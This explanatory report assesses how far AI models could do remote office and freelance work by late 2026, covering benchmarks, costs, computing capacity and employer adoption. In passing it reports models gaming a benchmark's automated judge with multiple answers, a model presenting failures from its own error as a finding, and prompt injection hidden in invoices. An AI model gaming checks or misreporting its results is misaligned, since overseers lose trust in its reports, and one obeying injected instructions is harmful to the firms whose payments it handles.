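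A low national share can be misleading for India and the Philippines, which sell remote services to the rest of the world. The Philippine outsourcing industry employed about 1.8 million people in 2024, according to its trade association, and India's technology and outsourcing industry employed more than five million, according to the trade body Nasscom. These are small fractions of very large workforces. But most of this work already reaches clients by phone or computer, so there is little doubt that it is remote. A call-centre agent in Manila has few in-person duties that would preserve the job if AI could handle the calls.

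Lower wages give these workers some protection. An AI system that costs less than an American accounts clerk may still cost more than a clerk in Manila. If it became cheaper than the clerk in Manila, an American firm could replace its Philippine contractors without any change in US employment.

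## How well does AI do remote work at the end of 2026?

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, matched or beat the human professional on about one in six of the real freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, the best published result on that test. On shorter office tasks with complete instructions, experts rated the best models' work at least as good as a professional's more than four times in five. Neither test covers a whole job, and the results differ so much mainly because the tests contain different kinds of work.

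### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on work that people have already done, nearly always for money. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI collected 240 finished projects, most from freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork. Each project has a written brief, the files needed for the job and the work the professional delivered. The AI gets the brief and the files and must produce its own version.

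Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) report in *Remote Labor Index* that the average project took a professional 28.9 hours and cost $632.60. The medians were only about 11.5 hours and $200, so some very large projects raise the averages. The projects span 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work, including game development, architecture, product design, video and data analysis. Brand and Burnham (2026) describe some of the public projects in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* One was to make a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of its features, which took the freelancer 60 hours. Another was to arrange "Singing in the Rain" for a particular list of instruments, which took 30 hours.

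To build the collection, the researchers hired 358 freelancers, who had worked an average of 2,341 hours through Upwork, and bought samples of their past work for about $41 apiece. They then cut 550 candidate projects to 240. They excluded physical work, work whose results take time to appear (such as improving a website's search ranking) and work that evaluators couldn't inspect in a web browser (such as back-end programming). They also excluded anything that involved talking to the client or working in a team. The remaining projects tend to produce things an evaluator can look at or listen to, and few resemble an accounts clerk's daily work.

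Three people compare each AI deliverable with the professional's and decide by majority whether it passes. A deliverable passes if it satisfies the brief as well as the professional's did and a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's deliverable passes.

The judges took 11 minutes on average and agreed with each other 94.4% of the time. High agreement was easy to reach because almost every project failed in 2025. Two judges who each passed 3% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the AI's work became more complex.

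A human would not necessarily score 100% either, because a second competent freelancer given the same brief would sometimes do worse than the first. Human-level work therefore means a score somewhere below 100%.

### From 2.5% to 15.8%

In October 2025 the best of the six agents tested, a commercial product called Manus, successfully completed six of 240 projects, an automation rate of 2.5%. OpenAI's GPT-5 completed four. The six that Manus completed were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, so they were cheaper than average.

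The researchers sorted the reasons for failure in roughly 400 evaluations. Poor quality affected 46% of the deliverables, missing or cut-off work 36%, and corrupt or unusable files 18%. Some deliverables had several of these faults. Typical failures included an eight-second video where the client wanted eight minutes, and a house that looked different from one picture to the next. The few successes were mostly in audio editing, logos and advertisements, written reports and interactive charts.

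Claude Opus 4.6 had raised the record to 4.2% by February 2026. In July three newer models beat it, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%.

The better figure for Fable 5's score is 15.8%, which is on the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Some reports, including the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76*, give 16.1%, probably because of an incomplete first count. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* says evaluators had judged only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. Thirty-five passes out of 218 is 16.1%, and 38 out of 240 is 15.8%, so the evaluators seem to have judged the other 22 projects later and passed three of them.

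With only 240 projects, luck could move the score by several percentage points. If the projects were a random sample of similar work, the 95% confidence interval for Fable 5 would run from about 12% to 21%.

The newest model on the leaderboard in late July was Fable 5, and Claude Fable 5.2 and the GPT-6 models seem to have no published scores. The latest result is therefore for a six-month-old model, and today's best rate is probably higher.

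Part of the rise since 2025 comes from better testing conditions. Brand and Burnham reported that the first evaluations stopped each agent after an hour and supplied little of the relevant software. By July each agent had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a budget of $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. A second AI also criticised the work as a demanding client would, and the agent revised it until the second AI accepted the work or the budget ran out.

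Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 both worked under the July conditions, in the same surrounding software, so the rise from 8.3% to 15.8% is better evidence than the whole rise from 2.5% that the models themselves improved.

Fable 5's failures were also less crude than the failures seen in 2025. One client wanted an existing engagement ring redrawn with a differently cut stone. Fable 5 produced a convincing picture, but closer inspection showed that the prongs holding the stone were rounded and poorly drawn. The Center for AI Safety showed three of the model's deliverables as examples and judged that a client would not have accepted any of them as finished work.

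### Automated judges and long projects

Human judges are slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried replacing them with an AI agent. The agent opened a human's deliverable and the tested model's, then decided whether a client would accept the model's. The researchers adjusted the agent's strictness until it passed 3.3% of the work from four earlier models, the same share that human judges had passed.

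The agent passed far too many of the newer models' projects. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people passed 8.3%. It still ranked the models nearly correctly.

One project shows how an AI judge can go wrong. The client wanted a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and had no surface textures. A judge can discover this only by opening the 3D file and inspecting it, and AI agents are still weak at using 3D software. When an AI judge scores a new AI model higher, part of the gain may come from work that only looks finished.

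The number of hours a remote task takes a person is a poor guide to whether AI can do it. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long the professional had taken, models did about as well on long projects as on short ones, and perhaps slightly better. Models still couldn't do some work that is quick for a skilled person, such as transcribing music or trying out a real-time game, but they finished some digital art and coding in minutes that would have taken a person hours.

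### GDPval and APEX-Agents

GDPval, a test from OpenAI, covers more ordinary office work. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work, and a task takes a professional seven hours on average. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a price quotation in Excel for a prospective client.

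OpenAI included an occupation if at least 60% of its tasks were digital. Some of the 44 occupations therefore also involve work in person, but the test covers only the digital tasks.

Experts in the same occupation compare the AI's work with a professional's, spending more than an hour on each comparison. They aren't told which is which, but can sometimes work it out, because Grok, for instance, occasionally referred to itself by name. On the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public, two experts reached the same verdict 71% of the time.

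The usual score is the share of comparisons in which the AI wins or ties. An AI exactly as good as the professionals would win as often as it lost, so it would score 50% plus half the share of ties. Claude Opus 4.1 led the first results with 47.6%. By February 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, including 14 points from ties, which put it well above parity (57%). GPT-5.5 reached 84.9% in April, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*.

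GDPval has probably become too easy to distinguish the best models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* does not list a GDPval result, though it lists results for other tests of professional work that are far from solved. On one of them, AutomationBench, GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4%, compared with 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Mercor, a company that hires professionals to write tests and training material for AI, ran newer models on GDPval's public tasks and on 132 similar tasks of its own. In Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 88.3% on the public tasks in November 2026 but 75.8% on the new ones. The new tasks may be harder, or developers may have trained their models on material resembling the public ones. Mercor does not explain how it graded the work, so these scores can't be treated as a continuation of OpenAI's results.

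Mercor's own test, APEX-Agents, covers three well-paid occupations: investment banking analyst, management consultant and corporate lawyer. According to Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*, professionals spent five to ten days creating each of 33 simulated workplaces, filled with documents and software. They then wrote 480 tasks that someone working there might face. The files include duplicates and unfinished work from unrelated projects, so the agent has to find what is relevant. The tasks take experts about two hours each. An AI judge grades the answers against a list of facts that experts drew up.

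The best model scored 30% on Mercor's APEX-Agents test in February 2026. By July, Mercor had noticed that models were raising their scores by giving several answers to questions that had only one, because the judge only checked whether the right answer appeared somewhere in the text. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mercor replaced the judge with one that gives such responses zero, cut the test to 80 tasks per occupation and made sure that each task had a single correct answer. Claude Fable 5.1 then completed 68.6% of the tasks on a single attempt. The clearer tasks raised scores overall, so the rise from 30% overstates the models' progress.

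In November Gemini 4 Carbon led with 84.2%, and Claude Fable 5.2 had 80.1%. These figures may not be comparable with September's either. Mercor sometimes ranks models by the average share of criteria they meet instead of the share of tasks they complete, and it doesn't label the November scores as one or the other.

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the tasks | Finished projects, mostly freelance | Written by professionals from experience | Written by professionals for simulated workplaces |
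| Main kind of work | Design, video, audio, 3D models | Reports, spreadsheets, presentations | Analysis in banking, consulting and law |
| Average human time | 29 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| Grading | People compare it with a professional's work | People compare it with a professional's work | AI checks it against a list of facts |
| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 74% | 30% |
| Latest best score | 15.8% (July) | 84.9% (April) | 84.2% (November, revised test) |

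### Why GDPval stood at 74% and the Remote Labor Index at 4%

Differences in grading probably explain little of this 70-percentage-point gap. In both tests, people compare the AI's work with a professional's, although asking them whether a client would accept the work may be stricter than asking which version they prefer.

The July results count against length as the explanation, because models did no better on the shorter freelance projects. Length had seemed more plausible because the freelance projects took four times as long on average, and Brand and Burnham mentioned it in February as one of two likely reasons.

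Their other reason, that models are weaker with images, sound and video than with text, fits the evidence better. Most GDPval tasks end in a document, spreadsheet or presentation, while most of the freelance projects end in something to watch, hear or build. The agents' successes in 2025 included written reports and charts made from code, which are similar to the work in GDPval.

Software limits also made the Remote Labor Index harder for agents. They work on a Linux computer, which can't run Photoshop or the design program Fusion 360, so they have to use free substitutes. Some early agents had to make video with a separate Google model that rendered text badly, which hurt any project that needed legible captions.

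Bookkeeping is closer to the work in GDPval than to Remote Labor Index projects such as animating earbuds, so the index probably understates how much of the accounts clerk's work AI can do. Mercor tests AI on 100 accounting tasks that involve accounting software, spreadsheets and PDFs. Gemini 4 Argon had the top score in November, 71.5%.

AI doesn't do all document work equally well, however. Mercor's leaderboards also include 1,749 legal tasks that attorneys built for the legal software company Harvey. Models are graded on finished work such as memos and contract revisions, and the best one scored 27.4%. A lawyer who looked only at APEX-Agents would get a very different impression of how close AI was to doing legal work. On customer-support tasks at a simulated bank with 700 policy documents, the best score was 59.8%.

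### Epoch AI tests its own jobs

Epoch AI, which published Brand and Burnham's comparison, also tested models on its own staff's work. In Hong, Burnham and Bye's *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), six leading models attempted five categories of regular work, including designing graphics and planning research projects. The models had to gather the background information and use the tools themselves. Staff then marked the results against requirements they would expect a human colleague to meet.

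Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came first, with work that met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would still have rejected or returned their work on every task if an employee had submitted it. The requirements vary in difficulty, and the models may have met mostly the easy ones.

The models failed mainly because of poor judgement. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but gave them too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about what the models could do. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's house style, but it packed so much information into a chart that nothing in it was clear. Both models did better at well-defined work such as coding and data analysis.

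A manager who received the pilot experiment would need to understand it well enough to notice the mistake. That could take nearly as long as doing the work, even though most items on the list were fine.

The average excludes making basic charts, a task Hong and colleagues removed from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that task. If Epoch keeps dropping tasks once AI can do them, its average score will understate how much of the work AI already does.

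Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, made a smaller attempt in February, described in *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026). He chose three tasks that he expected to be hard and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each trying to get an AI to produce a result he would use, but it failed at all three.

- Claude Code built a working copy of the web page for one of Epoch's economic models, which has more than 40 adjustable settings. Many of its predictions differed greatly from the original's, and some features were missing.
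- Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article from data that Ho supplied. After two rounds of feedback, with about forty comments in total, there were still so many small errors that he preferred to start again.
- Two agents tried to move a finished article from Google Docs to the newsletter service Substack. Claude struggled to copy and paste the text. ChatGPT Atlas managed that but invented the footnotes, and at one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

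The third task was routine work that normally took Ho about two hours. He put the chance that an AI could do it by the end of 2026 at 10%, with even odds by mid-2028. He gave the web page the same 10% chance by the end of 2026, with even odds by late 2027. He expected the article to be the last of the three that an AI could do, with a 5% chance by the end of 2026 and even odds around the end of 2028.

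Ho marked each task as a pass or a fail, while the October test scored individual requirements, so the 65% doesn't measure progress since February. The mistakes seem to have changed, though. The February agents got stuck on menus and footnotes. The October failures Hong and colleagues describe came from agents that could operate the tools but drew the wrong conclusion or couldn't tell what to leave out. Models had become better at using computers in the meantime. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use that gives partial credit, taking roughly 40 minutes per task.

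Both tests are small and depend on the opinion of people who were judging their own possible replacements. But the tasks come from one real workplace, and the people marking them knew what they needed the results for, which is rarely true of larger benchmarks.

### METR's time horizons

The fastest progress appears in METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR (2026) reported on 20 November that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

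Those tasks mostly involve software, partly because METR is interested in whether AI could automate AI research, which consists largely of programming and experiments. To calculate a horizon, METR also needs tasks that skilled people can attempt under the same conditions, with results it can check reliably. Software would be much easier to score than, for example, attempts to calm an angry supplier, because a program either passes its tests or doesn't.

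The horizon is far shorter for some other work. In February, Ho cited a finding that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's main figures, though they were growing at about the same rate. If that ratio still held, a horizon of 27 hours on METR's main measure would correspond to about 16 to 40 minutes for this work. The ratio may well have changed, because models have become much better at using computers.

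The freelance results are a stronger reason not to apply the 27-hour horizon to remote work in general. Half of the projects on the Remote Labor Index took a professional less than about 11.5 hours. A model with a 27-hour horizon for that kind of work should complete well over half of them, and no published result comes close. More fundamentally, a horizon makes sense only if longer tasks are harder for AI. That is true of coding, but the Center for AI Safety found that it wasn't true of its projects and decided not to report horizons for them.

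An employer would also want an AI to succeed more than half the time. A programmer who finished half of their three-day assignments would soon lose the job, though an AI with the same record might still be worth using if its failures cost little and were easy to spot.

### One good try and consistent success

A model that gets a task right once may get it wrong the next time. In *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November, Google researchers tested this on 18 models with 544 questions that people find easy. They built the questions from ones that some model had already answered wrongly. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but the average fell to 86% when answers had to be correct across repeated tries and close variants of each question.

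The share of questions on which the best models could fail thus rose from about 3% to 14%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text. This agrees with the results on freelance design work. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst.

Models are also inconsistent on professional tasks. On the September version of APEX-Agents, GPT-6 Astra was the most consistent model, completing 56.3% of the tasks in all four of its runs. Fable 5.1 had the highest score on a single attempt, 68.6%. Bennett and colleagues found that a model would sometimes search the simulated office's messages for missing details in one run but not in the next.

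If a model had a 68.6% chance of completing any task on each independent attempt, it would complete only 22% of tasks four times in a row. The actual figure of 56.3% is much higher, so the model's successes must be concentrated in tasks it does dependably.

### Unclear instructions, colleagues and months of context

Like the freelance projects, GDPval's tasks come with all the necessary information. On all three main benchmarks, the AI gets one set of instructions and can't ask the client to clarify a word like "modern" or show a rough draft before finishing.

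Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse on GDPval when they received less of the context. In its revised test, Mercor hid necessary details in emails, spreadsheets and documents, and told the models that they might find them there. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the messages in 93% of its runs, while Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only about 15%, although searching greatly improved their results. Those two models were evidently able to find the information but often failed to identify that it was missing.

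None of the three benchmarks tests work with colleagues. The Remote Labor Index excludes tutoring and project management because they require working with other people, and GDPval leaves out tasks that depend on communication, proprietary software or extensive unwritten knowledge. APEX-Agents includes old messages from colleagues, but the colleagues never reply, change their minds or need persuading.

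The tests can't measure learning on the job either, because they end after one assignment. Epoch AI has tried to measure it separately by having models repeatedly play a complex board game, *Earthborne Rangers*. *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) reported little evidence that the models learned from experience. Playing a board game is very different from office work, and the result predates the GPT-6 models, but it is consistent with Patel's complaints.

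Because of these omissions, the published scores can't show whether AI has met even the loose definition of a drop-in worker, which requires doing a whole job in one occupation. Epoch's test of AI on its own work comes nearest, and the AI fell short on every task. Better tests of parts of a job won't answer the question. Someone would have to give an AI a clerk's job for several months, with the clerk's manager and no engineers, and compare the accounts.

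Brand and Burnham concluded that even AI with near-perfect scores on the three benchmarks would change jobs before replacing them. People would spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning them, handing them to AI and checking the results, as programmers already did. Ho expected a similar change in his own job. If AI became better than Epoch's staff at preparing podcast questions, the hard part would become asking good follow-up questions during the recording.

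AI can nearly solve a benchmark of isolated software engineering tasks and still score low on building whole programs. By November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had scored 98.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-problem version of SWE-bench, according to Mercor. The same model had the top score on ProgramBench, at 20%. In that benchmark, an agent has to rebuild a program from scratch using only the original and its documentation.

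## How quickly could employers replace remote workers with AI?

AI probably already costs less than a person for remote work it can do reliably, and the chips due to ship by the end of 2027 could run tens of millions of AI workers. Employers would still need time to hand over the work. How much time depends on whether they could use a drop-in worker without the reorganisation that earlier technologies required.

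### What the AI has to cost

Suppose a firm gives every project to an AI first, has someone check the result, and pays a professional to redo the failures. Let *a* be the cost of the AI per project, *c* the cost of checking, *h* the professional's price and *s* the share of projects on which the AI succeeds. The firm then pays a + c + (1 − s)h per project on average, compared with h if it always hires the professional. Trying the AI first saves money when

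s > (a + c) / h.

The Remote Labor Index, which compares AI's work on real freelance projects with the original professional's, provides figures for a rough break-even calculation. The average project cost about $600. In the July tests, the Center for AI Safety capped spending per project at $50 for most models and $150 for Claude Fable 5. If checking were free and a model used its whole budget on every project, an employer would break even at a success rate of 8.3% with the $50 cap, or 25% with the $150 cap. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 8.3% of projects, so an employer using it would break even. An employer using Fable 5 would lose money, although it succeeded almost twice as often.

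Checking isn't free, of course. The index's judges took 11 minutes on average, which costs about $10 if the checker earns $55 an hour.

| | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget cap per project | $50 | $150 |
| Success rate | 8.3% | 15.8% |
| Success rate needed, with $10 of checking | 10% | 27% |
| Loss per project if it spends the whole budget | $10 | $65 |
| Average spending at which it breaks even | $40 | $85 |

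The Center for AI Safety set the caps so that most projects would finish without reaching them, which means the models' average spending was lower. If Fable 5 spent under $85 on average, which is quite possible, trying it first would have saved money.

A client who can tell in advance which projects suit an AI does much better. If a client has 240 projects at $600 each and Fable 5 would get 38 of them right, trying it on all of them costs $38,400 at the full budget, including checking, and saves $22,800 in fees, for a net loss of $15,600. If the client instead picks out 60 promising projects that include 30 of the 38, trying those costs $9,600 and saves $18,000, for a net gain of $8,400. The savings would be smaller in both cases if the AI's successes were mostly cheap projects, as they were in 2025.

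Using another AI to check the work would be risky. The Center for AI Safety's automated judge accepted more than twice as many of Opus 4.8's projects as people did, so people would have rejected more than half of the work it approved.

The same reasoning applies to a permanent post. An AI that did nearly all of the accounts clerk's work correctly would only have to cost less than the clerk, including the cost of supervision. If a manager on $55 an hour supervised it for two hours a week, that would cost $5,720 a year, leaving more than $43,000 of the clerk's $49,210 for the AI.

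### How fast prices are falling

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year, based on the cheapest way to reach fixed scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a PhD-level multiple-choice science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. Costs fall by about 66% a quarter just after a model first reaches a score, and by about 32% a quarter two years later.

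If costs fell 13-fold a year, Fable 5's $150 budget would drop below the $85 break-even point in under three months. But an employer's costs may not fall that fast. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) matched 21,024 posted prices to a scale of model capability and found that the price per token for a given capability fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026 (95% interval: about 10% to nearly 60%). At 40% a year, Fable 5 would take about 13 months to break even.

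The estimates differ partly because Roodman and Bye follow a buyer who switches to the cheapest adequate model as soon as it appears, while Zhu covers the whole range of models on sale. Prices per token also don't reflect how many tokens a model uses to finish a task. Zhu tried to measure the price of completed tasks and could not establish a decline, but the test was weak because it applied token counts from summer 2026 to all earlier months.

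Cheaper AI is worth trying on more work, but lower prices alone don't reduce the number of people a firm needs. If Fable 5 were free, a client would gain by trying it on every project but would still have to hire professionals for 84% of them. Lower AI prices don't reduce the cost of human checking either, so checking would make up a growing share of an AI worker's total cost.

### Whether there are enough chips

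Whatever the price per task, employers can't replace many remote workers with AI unless suppliers can run enough copies. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimated how many agents the coming chips could run. They converted projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component whose scarcity limits production, into AI chips for 2025 to 2027, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run at once. The result was 30 to 60 million simultaneous copies of Claude Fable 5, or 1.9 billion of the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to Epoch AI.

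An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, about four times as long as a full-time employee. Thirty million copies of Fable 5 would therefore work as many hours as about 126 million full-time employees, more than the 98 million Americans in "cognitive" occupations.

Most of that capacity will probably go to other things, such as training new models. In a separate revenue estimate, Li and Bye assumed that only 20% of the computing power would serve paying customers. That would leave 6 to 12 million copies worldwide, working as many hours as roughly 25 to 50 million people. Even the lower figure exceeds the 16.5 million Americans who do all their paid work at home. Delays in building data centres could mean that this capacity arrives after 2027.

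The number of hours AI can work does not show how many jobs it can replace. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* put the number at about 7 million in an earlier calculation, but warned against concluding that 7 million people were about to lose their jobs, because AI could not do many tasks that people can.

Employers will also have to compete for computing capacity. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for AI output seemed to be growing much faster than supply. If that continues, AI companies can charge more for their best models, and a firm replacing programmers may outbid one replacing accounts clerks. Li and Bye thought a glut was also possible. Their estimates imply AI revenues of $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year, but the leading developers would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 even if their revenues kept growing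 fivefold annually. A glut would make AI workers very cheap and give the companies selling them a strong incentive to help employers through the transition.

### The argument for a sudden jump

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argued that the economic value of AI might jump even if its abilities improved steadily. To get much out of the models of 2024, a firm had to redesign its workflows and build software around the models, which takes years. A drop-in worker would need none of this. If developers produced one before most firms had finished integrating the earlier models, firms could skip the rest of that work and hand whole jobs to the AI at once.

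Suppose existing models could in principle do 40% of the work of a firm's clerks, but integration is slow, so after a year the firm has automated only 10%. If a drop-in worker becomes available then, the firm can go from 10% to nearly 100% without finishing the integration project. A manager who expects this may postpone the project, which would make the eventual jump larger.

Anthropic found that people use AI for far fewer tasks than it could in theory speed up, which is good evidence that firms have a backlog of uses for AI they haven't yet adopted. The premise that a drop-in worker would need no integration is weaker, because OpenAI's "AI coworkers" still come with engineers from OpenAI.

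### Later but faster

In *Workflows and Automation*, the economist Philip Trammell sets out another theory, which predicts a jump in automation without requiring a drop-in worker. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* summarised it as automation arriving later but faster than expected. Trammell argues that employers hire people for jobs instead of buying tasks one at a time because doing one task makes a person better at related ones.

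Trammell gave an example in Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026). A programmer spends half of an eight-hour day writing code and half debugging it, and AI learns to write the code. This would save four hours if the programmer could debug the AI's code at normal speed, but people debug their own code faster than someone else's. If the programmer works at 80% of normal speed on the AI's code, debugging takes five hours and the saving is three. At half speed, debugging takes all eight hours and there is no saving. Once AI can also debug, it saves the full eight hours, so automating the second half of the job has a larger effect than automating the first.

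An experiment by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin supports the premise. They had programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, some with an AI assistant and some without. Those with the assistant averaged 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for the others, and the gap was widest on debugging. But the experiment only tested learning in a single short session, and it doesn't show how much slower an experienced programmer would be at checking an AI's code.

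*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by considering the effort of checking AI's work. In its model, AI can carry out several consecutive steps as a "chain", and a person checks only the final result. Checking takes the same effort however long the chain is, so adding a step saves work but makes the whole chain more likely to fail.

Suppose an accounts routine has six steps, each taking a clerk ten minutes. Briefing the AI and checking its result takes eight minutes, whether it does one step or all six, and the clerk tries again if the result is wrong. If the AI succeeds at each step with probability p, a chain of n steps takes 8/pⁿ minutes of the clerk's time on average. At 60% per step, using the AI takes longer than the hour needed by hand, however the steps are grouped. At 80%, checking every step saves nothing, because each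 one takes 8/0.8 = 10 minutes, but letting the AI run all six steps and checking only the final result takes about half an hour. At 90%, doing the same takes about 15 minutes.

Better AI may barely help a firm until it passes a threshold, and then lead the firm to reorganise work abruptly. Demirer and colleagues tested parts of this idea with data on how people use Claude. Among occupations with the same share of tasks suited to AI, those where the suitable tasks were scattered through the workflow used AI for fewer of them. People were also more likely to give AI a step when it also did the neighbouring ones. Both results fit the idea that AI takes over chains of adjacent steps. But a language model supplied the order of the steps in each occupation, and the tests compare occupations at one point in time, so they do not show any firm crossing a threshold.

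If firms reach their thresholds at different enough times, employment across the economy could decline gradually even though each firm changes abruptly. A firm with tidy records, for example, might reach its threshold two years before a firm without them. Firms are more likely to reach their thresholds together if a new model removes a weakness that held all of them back, such as AI's inability to learn on the job. The Windfall Trust concluded that governments should strengthen the safety net before displacement begins, because retraining programmes set up afterwards would come too late.

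### What could slow employers down

An AI doing a clerk's job could see suppliers' bank details and prepare payments. Strangers can try to exploit that access by hiding instructions to the model in an invoice. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that this kind of attack, known as prompt injection, was unlikely ever to be fully solved. Firms already limit the damage when fraudsters deceive human clerks by requiring a second person to approve large payments, and this would work for an AI too. But the same trick may work on the AI at every firm that uses the same model, whereas different clerks may not all fall for it. Banks and hospitals have good reason to replace workers slowly until they know how to contain that risk.

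Much of what a clerk knows isn't written down, such as which suppliers will wait for payment and which will stop deliveries. Aschenbrenner expected an AI to learn this as a new employee does, from documents, messages and colleagues. That is reasonable where staff communicate in writing, and an AI can read ten years of email that no new employee would open. It is less plausible where the departing clerk was the only person who knew. Firms lose such knowledge whenever someone leaves, but rarely from a whole department at once. Replacing people gradually would avoid much of the problem but would slow the transition.

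Firms are legally responsible for what their software tells people. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Employers are also liable for their employees' mistakes, so they already know how to insure against this kind of liability. Licensing rules are stricter, because they reserve some acts, such as signing an audit or representing a client in court, for qualified people. But they restrict who signs the work more than who prepares it, so an accounting firm could keep two partners to sign and use AI for the preparation that eight junior accountants used to do.

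A firm can save wages by replacing workers with AI without reorganising, but it may have to reorganise to get other benefits. If an AI closes the month's accounts in an hour but managers still take a week to approve them, the firm gains little from the speed unless it changes how it makes decisions. It would still save the clerk's wage, which is what matters for whether it keeps the clerk.

Staff and customers may resist too. Employees have little reason to train a system that will replace them, and managers may not want smaller teams. After a strike in 2023, Hollywood's screenwriters won a contract that bars studios from requiring them to use AI. In a Gartner survey of 5,728 customers later that year, 64% preferred companies not to use AI in customer service.

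Employers can avoid much of the conflict with staff by not hiring people to fill vacancies. The United States has about 1.6 million accounts clerks and about 170,000 openings for them each year. If employers used AI to fill every opening and dismissed no one, the number of clerks would fall by roughly a tenth a year and halve in about seven years. A much faster decline would require layoffs, or new firms that never employed clerks taking business from those that do.

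### Organisations as the limit

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan gave a general argument for expecting slower change in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that how soon its effects arrive will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability.

Kapoor and Narayanan use electricity as a precedent for AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Factory owners gained little at first from swapping a steam engine for an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they redesigned their buildings and production lines around many small motors and retrained their workers.

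The disagreement with Aschenbrenner is about whether a drop-in worker would be more like an electric motor or a new employee. Employers absorb new employees quickly. US employers hire roughly five million people in a typical month without redesigning anything. If an AI could start work in the same way, the history of electricity would be a poor guide to how quickly employers could replace remote workers.

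Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan have a partial answer. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Most office jobs include both, so while the gap lasts, firms will have systems that do part of a job very well, and they will need to reorganise work to use them. But this part of the argument rests on a limit in AI's capability, and it would no longer hold if models learned to handle open-ended work.

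### The precedent of offshoring

Moving office work abroad resembles giving it to AI. In both cases, the work has to be doable by phone or computer, the replacement costs much less than the original worker, and the employer worries about security, unwritten knowledge and responsibility for mistakes.

In 2007 the economist Alan Blinder estimated that 22% to 29% of US jobs could move abroad within a decade or two. He rated occupations by whether the worker had to be at a particular place and whether the service lost quality when delivered from a distance. He did not forecast how many of these jobs would move.

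Another economist, Adam Ozimek, checked what had happened by 2019. Of 26 occupations in Blinder's most vulnerable group, 15 had grown over the previous decade and 11 had shrunk. Together, the 26 had lost fewer than 200,000 jobs. The next most vulnerable group had gained more than 1.5 million. Many of the jobs had become remote but stayed in the country.

Offshoring still happened on a large scale. The outsourcing and technology industries of India and the Philippines together employ nearly seven million people, but they took decades to reach that size. Some American occupations might also have grown faster without offshoring.

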